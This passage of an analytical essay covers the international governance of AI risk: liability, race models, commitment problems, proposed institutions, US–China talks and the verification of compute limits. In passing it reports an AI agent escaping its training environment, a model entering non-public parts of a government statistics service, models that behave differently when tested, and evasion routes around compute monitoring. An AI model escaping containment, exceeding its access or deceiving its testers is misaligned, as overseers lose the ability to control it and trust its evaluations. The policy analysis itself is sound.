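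Coordination also has drawbacks. Governments give up some control and lose chances to try different rules, and countries with different values may negotiate for years. Keohane's test was whether a framework's benefits outweigh the burden of building it. That test is harder to pass for AI than for sulphur, because nobody yet knows which safety rules work, and a mistaken worldwide rule would affect every country.

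### Who could sue whom

Suing a foreign developer is hard even over a small harm. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing the American company OpenAI for defamation because its chatbot, ChatGPT, had wrongly linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. He did not sue. An Australian court would have had to decide whether it had jurisdiction, whose law applied, and whether OpenAI was liable for what its system had written. Collecting damages in the United States would also have been hard, because a 2010 law stops American courts from enforcing many foreign defamation judgments.

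People harmed by AI often have more than one company to sue. In another of Tran's examples, a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a model that the American company Meta has released for anyone to use. A patient who follows its bad advice can sue the local firm at home, but Meta's liability is legally unsettled. The patient's clearest claim is therefore against the local firm, which is probably less able to pay than Meta.

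Victims must also prove what went wrong. Bengio and colleagues note that a harm can be difficult to trace to a design choice, especially when the developer keeps its risk management private and several companies contributed to the product. The European Union revised its product liability law to help claimants prove such links, but never adopted a separate directive on AI liability. The European rule that let Dutch growers sue a French mine in Dutch courts covers defendants based in the Union, and most of the largest AI developers have their headquarters elsewhere. A government could take up its citizens' claims, as the United States did for the farmers near Trail, but only if the developer's government agreed to a tribunal.

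### An illustration: a $50 trillion accident

Better courts would not solve the problem for the largest harms. Take some invented figures. Releasing a new model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that does $50 trillion of damage, more than a third of what the world produces in a year. The expected harm is

$50 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $5 billion.

The developer is worth $1 trillion and cannot lose more than that, so its expected liability is at most

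$1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million.

One of the most valuable companies in the world faces 2 percent of the expected harm and is judgment-proof, like the small reactor operators in Shavell's argument.

Now suppose that another six months of testing would cost the developer $1 billion and halve the risk.

| | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Developer's expected liability, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
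| Release now | 1 in 10,000 | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Release after testing | 1 in 20,000 | $2.5 billion | $50 million |

The testing costs $1 billion and prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm, but it saves the developer only $50 million. Even that figure is too high if the accident would ruin the company anyway, because a court would then have nothing left to take and liability would add no reason for care. The managers would also have to live through the disaster, which gives them other reasons for care, but those reasons don't grow with the number of foreigners at risk.

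In Coase's hypothetical world, where bargaining takes no time or money, the people at risk would pay for the testing. But the testing would be worth only about 30 cents to each of the world's 8 billion people, too little for anyone to spend even a minute negotiating. Anyone who refused to pay would also get the same protection.

A government could act for its citizens, but its country would get only part of the benefit. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if losses were proportional to output, testing would be worth about $625 million to Americans, less than it costs. The US government would have no selfish reason to pay for the testing or to order an American company to pay for it. It would need contributions from other countries, or their promise to impose the same cost on their own developers. If the risk were larger or the tests cheaper, the United States would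 gain by acting alone, as it did with CFCs.

### Compensation without a lawsuit

Tran looks at schemes that pay victims without making them prove fault. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization, UNICEF and Covax, the programme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, set up one such scheme for people injured by the vaccines. Victims in countries with weak courts could claim compensation, and manufacturers could supply those countries without fearing lawsuits in each one.

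Nuclear power offers a model for larger losses. In the 1950s American companies hesitated to build reactors because an accident might cost more than anyone would insure. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy private insurance up to a limit and backed it with a federal guarantee. The European system now has three layers: at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from member states together. The €1.5 billion total is far more than the limits in force at the time of Chernobyl, but it would cover less than 0.01% of a $50 trillion loss.

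Tran raises several objections to copying these schemes. Governments backed vaccine makers because vaccination protects everyone, whereas private companies develop AI mainly for profit. A public guarantee would let these companies keep their profits while taxpayers covered the losses, and it would give them less reason to be careful. The nuclear treaties direct all claims to the reactor's operator, a large firm that controls the danger. Claims over AI have no equally obvious target, because the company closest to the victim may be a start-up and the company that trained the model may not know how others use it. Countries with little AI industry would also ask why they should pay into a fund for other countries' accidents.

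These objections are weaker for modest harms, such as the bad medical advice, where a fund could compensate people whom the courts would not. For a catastrophe, a fund would be useful mainly if it charged developers in advance according to the risk they created. A charge of $5 billion for the release in the illustration would make the developer take the whole expected harm into account, and spending $1 billion on testing would halve the charge. But whoever set the charge would have to know that the risk was 1 in 10,000.

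### Hidden facts and honest disagreement

Nobody knows how dangerous an advanced AI model is, but developers know more than outsiders, including what they trained it on, what went wrong during training and how it did in their tests. They also use more capable models internally than those they sell. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the cost of training the largest models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so independent scientists can't build their own to check. Nor can a government measure the danger of a foreign model from its own territory, as Norwegian meteorologists could measure British sulphur in Norway, at least until someone uses the model there.

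Developers are partly ignorant too, because they cannot fully explain why a model gives a particular answer, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", because a government that acts early may adopt a useless or harmful rule, while one that waits for proof may wait too long.

People can therefore disagree honestly about the size of the risk, and this undermines Coase's result in a different way from lying. Suppose the public puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 1,000 and the developer puts it at 1 in a million. Assume for now that the developer could pay for all the damage. If the developer is liable, it thinks the $1 billion of testing would save it only $25 million, so it releases the model untested. If the developer isn't liable, the public has to pay for the testing. It thinks the testing is worth $25 billion,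 so it buys it, provided it can act as one. Whether the testing happens depends on who holds the right, even though bargaining is free and neither side has hidden anything.

Under liability, the developer decides whether to test. But companies that think a technology is safe are more likely to build it, so those that build it may be more optimistic than the evidence warrants. A regulator who requires testing avoids that bias, though regulators can misjudge risks too.

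### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

Developers also bargain with one another, and more information does not always help in those bargains. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled a race to build powerful AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In its simplest form, two teams each have a random skill level between 0 and 1 and choose a level of care, s, in the same range. The team with the higher value of skill minus s finishes first, and its system is safe with probability s. In the most hostile version, a team values only winning with a safe system.

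If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose s = 1/2, and the race ends in disaster half the time. At that level, taking slightly more care, ε, raises a team's payoff by ε/2, because each team wins half the time. It also lowers the team's chance of winning by ε, which reduces its payoff by εs, the same amount.

If both teams know both skills, the leader can take only as much care as its lead, because with any more the rival could overtake it by taking less. A lead of 0.2 means an 80 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 means a 20 percent chance. The average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from one half to two-thirds. Knowing the skills reduces the risk when the lead is large but increases it when the lead is small, and in this model the increase outweighs the reduction.

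A small change in the assumptions can reverse that. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a rival is close behind, and skips safety tests if it thinks that chance is above some threshold. If the threshold is 50 percent, the developer runs all its tests while it is uncertain, but learning the truth makes it skip them in the 40 percent of cases where the rival is close. If the threshold is 30 percent, it skips the tests while it is uncertain, but learning the truth leads it to run them in the 60 percent of cases where the rival is not close. Publishing everyone's progress would therefore help most if developers are already racing out of fear, and would do most harm if they are calm because they don't realise how close their rivals are.

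Whether developers must race depends on how dangerous they think racing is. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) treats AI development as a coordination failure if each developer does better by pressing on whatever the others do, but all do better if all hold back than if all press on. Dasdan's index, which is based on the author's own ratings, ranks controlling AI breakthroughs as harder than dealing with climate change or nuclear weapons.

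It is doubtful that pressing on is always better. Say that two developers get 100 each if both hold back. If one presses on alone, it gets 150, but with probability r it causes a disaster that leaves it with nothing. It gains by pressing on only if

150(1 − r) > 100,

that is, if r is below one-third. A developer that puts the risk at 10 percent will break any agreement it can break in secret. One that puts it at 50 percent will keep the agreement as long as it trusts the other to do so, and needs only evidence that its rival is holding back. So evidence about the danger can change what kind of agreement would hold.

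### Promises from a party that is about to become stronger

An agreement may fail even between parties who agree on every fact. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the damage of war. One reason is that a state that will soon be stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so a weakening rival may fight now to avoid having to accept bad terms then.

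Suppose AI will bring two countries, A and B, combined gains of 10 this year and 200 in later years. They are equally strong today, but A is about to pull so far ahead that it could keep 90 percent of the later gains. B can challenge A now, for example by sabotaging its data centres. That would waste 20 and leave each with half of the remaining 190, or 95. Sharing the full 210 equally would give each 105. A can promise to share, but B knows that nobody could later stop A from keeping 180 of the 200. Even if A handed over all 10 of this year's gains, B would expect only 30 in total. B therefore challenges A, and each ends up 10 worse off than if they had shared.

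No rule on liability or exchange of information would prevent this, because the problem is the future balance of power. B would need to receive something today that is worth at least another 65 and that A could not take back. This might be a stake in A's AI companies or control of some of the computers they rely on, but a much stronger A might cancel the shares or seize the computers. Such guarantees are worth less the more AI changes the balance of power.

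The economist Daron Acemoglu found the same difficulty within countries in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). If political bargains worked as Coase's do, citizens could pay a ruler to give up harmful policies, and every country would have good ones. But no court stands above the ruler to enforce the deal. A ruler who keeps power can take the payment and break the promise, and one who gives it up can't make the citizens keep paying.

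A developer that expected to build a system far more capable than any human might sincerely promise to share the benefits, but it would have to keep that promise after others had lost much of their power to insist on it. This argument is strongest if one developer quickly pulls far ahead. If several remain close together, each still needs customers, suppliers and the goodwill of governments, so ordinary promises are more reliable.

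### Could AI agents do the bargaining?

AI might also make bargains easier. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, could lower the cost of negotiating so much that bargaining would replace much regulation. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a family has a child with asthma, and its agent quotes a high price for diesel lorries to use the street. A delivery company's agent compares that price with the cost of another route and chooses the cheaper option. If a neighbour needs to get to hospital, every agent drops its price at once, whereas a ban on lorries would treat all these cases alike.

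The proposal would remove many of the obstacles to bargaining in the illustration. Agents could collect 30 cents from each of 8 billion people at almost no cost. They could also find the people affected by a harm and organize them, which took the farmers near Trail years.

Even when negotiating is easy, people can still exaggerate their demands or stay away from the talks. Krier imagines homeowners whose agents negotiate with a property developer. Each owner privately states the lowest price he would accept, and software turns the figures into a single offer. Krier thinks owners would then do best to answer honestly, because all receive the same price. But if every owner must consent, the price has to satisfy the most demanding one, who can raise it by exaggerating. Krier suggests taxing owners on the price they state, which would discourage exaggeration but requires somebody with the power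 to tax.

George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if each person's valuation is private and everyone must agree, the chance of carrying out a worthwhile project can fall towards zero as the group grows. This holds for every possible bargaining procedure, so faster negotiators cannot avoid it. Free riding would also continue, since an agent that served its owner faithfully would advise letting others pay for the testing.

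Krier himself makes two large exceptions. He leaves catastrophic risks to the state, which must forbid some actions outright, because someone who wants to release a deadly pathogen will not bargain with the victims. He also relies on the state to enforce contracts, since the lorry company might refuse to pay. He hopes agents might one day help with disputes between countries, but no state enforces contracts between them. His proposal is most convincing for noise, traffic and local pollution, where courts exist and nobody faces ruin.

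AI agents may create new problems even in ordinary markets. Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that agents will make it easier to search, communicate and write contracts. But they also expect markets to become congested with easily sent messages, and prices to become harder to compare. They leave open whether people will be better off overall.

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2025 Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which 100 agents acting for customers dealt with 300 acting for businesses. The best models came close to the ideal outcome when their searches found the right businesses, but they did much worse as the market grew. They also tended to take the first offer they received, which made speed 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as quality.

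Giorgio Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested restraint more directly. Groups of five agents shared a resource, such as a lake whose fish recovered only if the agents left enough of them, and could talk between catches. Even the best model preserved the resource in fewer than 54 percent of runs, and most did far worse. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Models have improved greatly since both experiments, so today's agents would probably make fewer blunders, but a more skilful agent might still take too many fish if that suited its owner.

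### The developers try to agree

In late 2026 the leading American developers began to bargain over their own restraint. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, but their support did not commit any of them to slow down. With so few companies involved, it was easy to find the parties and get them to talk, although competition law can make rivals wary of agreeing to hold back a product.

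That month, OpenAI unilaterally paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from the closed environment in which it was being trained, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI described the pause as "a real competitive cost". Its rivals shared whatever safety the pause brought without having to pause themselves.

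On 29 September the heads of AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes independent audits and protections against systems gaining unauthorised access (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The audits could reduce private information if the auditors see enough. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and they do little to solve the commitment problem.

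Amodei asked for stronger enforcement in a second essay in November. He wanted a law giving the US government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Unlike a promise between companies, a law would have an enforcer, though only for companies within its reach. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

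An agreement to limit capability also needs something to measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p to each piece of text that actually comes next, then

perplexity = exp(average of −log p).

A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, the stage in which a model is trained on a huge body of text, and often report its logarithm, called the loss.

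Pachocki also published OpenAI's own scores, while acknowledging that they show competitors where the company stands. Revealing its position makes the disclosure more believable than a speech in favour of safety. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, called perplexity "a natural metric to track" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a proposal based on the measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, than surrender human control over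 the future. But as Constantin reports, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The proposal therefore began to address the information problem but did little to address commitment.

Perplexity has a serious gap as a measure because it misses the gains developers make after pretraining through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards success. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of the progress between those two models.

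In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), released the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Lorica adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

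Ivanov used models that anyone can download to estimate how much a limit might slow progress, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, two years of progress would take nearly four under a fixed limit. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown a limit could cause, because companies would put more effort into methods it didn't restrict, and is unsure whether the result applies to those companies.

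Slowing progress by up to half could still be valuable if safety researchers used the time well. But each company calculates its own perplexity score, and scores also vary with the test text and with how a model splits words into pieces. Perplexity is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, and a poorer one to whether it is dangerous, whereas the ozone negotiators could count tonnes of CFCs, the chemicals that did the damage.

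Kaplan's reply improved on a one-sided gesture because two rivals had now disclosed private information within two weeks of each other. But neither offered to pay for harm to outsiders, and neither the people at risk nor Chinese developers took part in the exchange. OpenAI acknowledges that countries have a growing security interest in developing the most capable systems, so a government could urge its companies to exceed any limit they had agreed among themselves.

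## Institutions proposed and begun for AI

The developers' proposals of late 2026 had nobody to enforce them and no Chinese participants. Governments could provide enforcement and bring China in, and researchers have been designing international bodies to do this since 2023. The best-known designs are in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023). The paper's starting point is similar to Keohane's. Dangerous AI systems create externalities across borders, and a country that expects to gain from being ahead in AI has a reason not to regulate its own companies.

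Ho and colleagues describe four bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to establish what is known about the risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps check that they comply. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems. An AI Safety Project, patterned on the European physics laboratory CERN, would give safety researchers access to computers and AI models.

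The table sorts such ideas by the obstacle each would remove.

| Obstacle to a bargain | What an institution could do | Nearest thing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or hidden facts | Assess risks jointly, report incidents | A UN scientific panel, joint tests by national institutes, a US–China incident channel |
| Unsettled liability | Set common standards, make each state answer for its developers | National and European law, but no treaty on who pays |
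| Costly deals that nobody enforces | Provide a standing forum, verify compliance | A UN dialogue and a US–China dialogue, neither with inspectors |
| Countries that stay out | Tie market access to compliance | European rules for AI sold in Europe |

The collaborative would also work as a side payment, since a country might accept safety rules in return for access to the best systems. But the reward would be the very technology the rules are meant to control. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a general-purpose system useful to a hospital may also be useful to an attacker, which limits how widely the collaborative could share it. They also worry that the commission could become politicized, that standards could go out of date within months, and that companies might refuse to let the safety project study their models.

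### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, focuses on getting countries to join. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions by checking whether their governments had adequate rules for AI companies and enforced them, rather than by inspecting the companies' models itself. Other governments would enforce certification by refusing imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell those jurisdictions chips and other inputs that AI needs.

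Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, and the United States stops airlines from adding American routes if their home regulator fails a US assessment. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat customers from those countries with more suspicion.

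The scheme settles part of the liability question by making each government responsible for the developers on its territory, as Canada was for the smelter at Trail. It also keeps the international body small and away from trade secrets. Its weak point is the import ban, which would be hard to apply to goods made with AI. The ozone treaty's members found a similar ban impractical for goods made with CFCs but not containing them, and AI leaves even less trace in a shirt designed with its help or a contract it drafted. A ban on AI services or chips would be much easier to apply. Excluding the United States or China would also hurt the countries doing the excluding. If no country dared refuse a certificate to a large country, the scheme would restrain only small ones.

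The European Union applies a version of this rule on its own. Its AI Act covers any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act reaches American and Chinese companies because they want European customers. It cannot reach models that a company uses only internally, outside the EU, and some of the worst risks might first appear in those models.

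The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Its parties must provide remedies when AI systems violate human rights, but they need not apply the convention to national security. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would have its headquarters in Shanghai and focus largely on access to AI for developing countries. The strictest of these proposals is a draft treaty published in 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs and track AI chips to enforce the cap.

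### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies, both limited to civilian uses of AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals rather than as delegates. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The panel reviews existing research and writes a yearly report, which must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

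The panel is close to the commission that Ho and colleagues described. Unlike EMEP, the acid rain monitoring network, it has no instruments of its own. It also has no right to test a model or see a company's records, so it depends on what developers and independent researchers choose to publish. It can narrow honest disagreement about that published evidence but can do little about facts that a company keeps to itself.

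The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a meeting open to all UN members and to companies, scientists and campaigners. It cannot adopt binding rules. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York in 2027. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*, six months of consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions, and the agenda had four themes: AI's opportunities, the gap between rich and poor countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States took part at working level, through an adviser from the White House science office.

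In the submissions, only governments put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups chose safety. Governments with little AI industry are therefore likely to ask for something in return for supporting safety rules, as poorer countries did before they joined the ozone treaty, but nobody has yet offered them a fund.

### The national institutes

Several governments have institutes that test AI models, and these institutes formed a network in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name drops the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from their own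 names.

The network's members run the same tests on the same models and compare results. This matters because two governments cannot agree on a limit if their laboratories disagree about whether a model exceeds it. But the network cannot order a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. The British and American institutes began by testing under voluntary agreements, which a developer can end if it dislikes the findings. China was not a founding member. It has a separate association of research bodies that represents it abroad, so the network doesn't give the two leading AI powers a shared set of measurements.

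### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials held a first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the American technical experts and the Chinese political and foreign policy officials who attended. Later that year, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Dialogue*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

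The second attempt began in trade talks. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a way for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Associated Press' *Bessent* (2026)). China's commerce ministry described those talks as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the governments published their results.

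China and the United States published separate texts instead of signing one. The seventh item in the Chinese list, given in full in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House fact sheet calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers, and says both leaders agreed to use that term. The Chinese list doesn't use it. The name could affect the scope. For example, an ordinary chatbot that helps a criminal break into a bank is AI, but few people would call it superintelligence.

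The dialogue has two members and no published budget or secretariat, and it can only hold talks. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week earlier, Bessent said in a speech that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that the US side expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate meeting.

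Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global AI rules, while Xi urged the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A three-way meeting with Russian President Vladimir Putin produced no new agreement on advanced technology either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

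The one new result on AI was an understanding that Bessent described afterwards to the broadcaster CNBC. He said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is one official's spoken account, and it doesn't define a "major" operation or how much a person must do to be "involved". An officer who approves a hundred computer-chosen targets in a minute might count. Neither government could check from outside whether the other was complying, so the understanding will hold only as far as each wants human control for its own reasons. Both probably want it to some extent, because generals don't like losing control of their weapons.

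The two sides have also kept their most valuable concessions out of these talks. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States left controls on chip exports out of the September talks on the alert system. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips were still open after the meeting. China wants advanced chips and the United States wants to know what China does with them, so a trade is easy to imagine. Keeping the subjects apart protects a modest channel from a bitter dispute, but it also limits what the dialogue can offer.

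### What would set off a warning

The two governments have not publicly settled what should trigger a notice. The American proposal in September referred to incidents that could affect national security. In November, Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving a country's own models. Neither government's summary defines an incident, and in mid-November EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Public accounts of the Shenzhen meeting added nothing on these points.

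The nuclear notification convention has a physical trigger, a release of radioactive material. AI incidents are harder to define. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service run by Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached records about individual patients. It is unclear whether this incident was serious, because the model entered a foreign government's system but did no known damage. Either way, the affected country was Australia, which is not a party to the channel.

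Lawmakers have defined AI incidents for use within their own jurisdictions. The European AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. California's 2025 law on advanced AI also covers some cases in which nobody has yet been hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A definition that includes such cases is more useful for warning, but governments will be more reluctant to accept it because they would have to admit to near misses that their rivals might never have noticed.

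A little arithmetic shows why that matters. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a government 5, in embarrassment and in what it reveals about its systems. If the rival notices the incident by itself and takes it for an attack, the cost is 100. Let m be the chance of that happening without a warning, and assume that a warning prevents it. The government gains from reporting only if

100m > 5,

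that is, if m is above 5 percent. It will report a runaway program that is already attacking the rival's networks, and keep quiet about a model that nearly escaped from a laboratory at home. The first kind of notice can prevent a war. The second would teach both countries more about the danger, and a voluntary channel gives them little reason to send it.

Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for a warning and a shared idea of how to respond, each side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. A communication line also helps only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for "a habit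 of talking". Using the line routinely would at least show whether anyone answers.

Each government can also warn only about what it knows. If a company does not have to tell its own government about a near miss, the channel will carry no warning of it. A domestic reporting requirement may therefore improve the channel more than better equipment would.

### What a limit on training would have to measure

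On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" the automated development of AI. Governments could then decide whether to use these tools to slow development. The signatories cannot commit their employers, but they know the technology. They are asking for a way for rivals in different countries to see that everyone has slowed down, which no company can build by itself.

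The simplest thing to limit is the amount of computation that goes into training. It equals

number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

If the limit on a training run were 10²⁶ operations, reaching it in 90 days would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves perhaps 40 percent of that during training, which comes to about 3 × 10²¹ operations over 90 days. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as a few tens of thousands of homes. A building that housed them would be difficult to hide from satellites or from the electricity company.

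A developer could hide the run much more easily inside a larger building. The biggest data centres have many times that number of chips and spend much of their time answering customers' questions, and a satellite picture looks the same whatever the chips are calculating. A developer could also spread the run over a year, using only 8,000 chips. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, too. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. On that trend, after four years a developer could match the forbidden model with a hundredth of the computation, or some 320 chips for 90 days, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

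Akash Wasil and colleagues list ten ways to check compliance with an agreement in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Some need no permission from the country under inspection, such as satellite images, energy and customs data, and whistleblowers. Others require access to data centres, chip factories or developers. The rest rely on chips that could report their location or use.

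Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes in detail one way to verify how AI models are trained. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would keep a log of the training run, and an inspector would repeat parts of the run to check whether the fingerprints matched. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock.

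The inspector need not repeat much. Suppose the log has 10,000 segments and the developer has falsified 100 of them. If the inspector picks 300 at random, the chance of missing every false one is about

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

An inspection that uses 3 percent as much computation as the original run catches the developer 95 percent of the time. The inspector needs the training data and the code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. The inspector would have to repeat the work on machines that both sides trust and from which neither can copy anything. Nobody has yet built a system for this that the United States and China would both accept.

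Reinforcement learning makes it harder to distinguish training from serving customers, because a model trained this way spends much of its training producing answers, as it does for customers. One possible check is to limit the speed of connections between groups of chips, since conventional training needs thousands of chips to exchange large amounts of data constantly, while answering questions doesn't. But developers can spread reinforcement learning over many separate groups and combine the results later, so an inspector might have to see samples of the chips' work.

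In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that governments could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and staff who report violations. Combining methods catches more violations but also raises more false alarms. If three methods each miss half of all violations, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only one in eight. But if each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly accusing an innocent country, the chance that at least one does so is about 14 percent. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for handling disputed alarms as much as it needs sensors. Baker and colleagues add that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, which supports the employees' case for starting now.

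Tracking chips would be easiest while a few suppliers make nearly all of them, but that concentration is weakening. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it may still buy because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was many years behind (AsiaOne). As China makes more of its own chips, Western suppliers' records will cover a smaller share of the world's chips, and inspectors would need access to Chinese factories. Export controls may therefore protect the American lead now while making a later agreement harder to verify.

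### A limit can erase a lead

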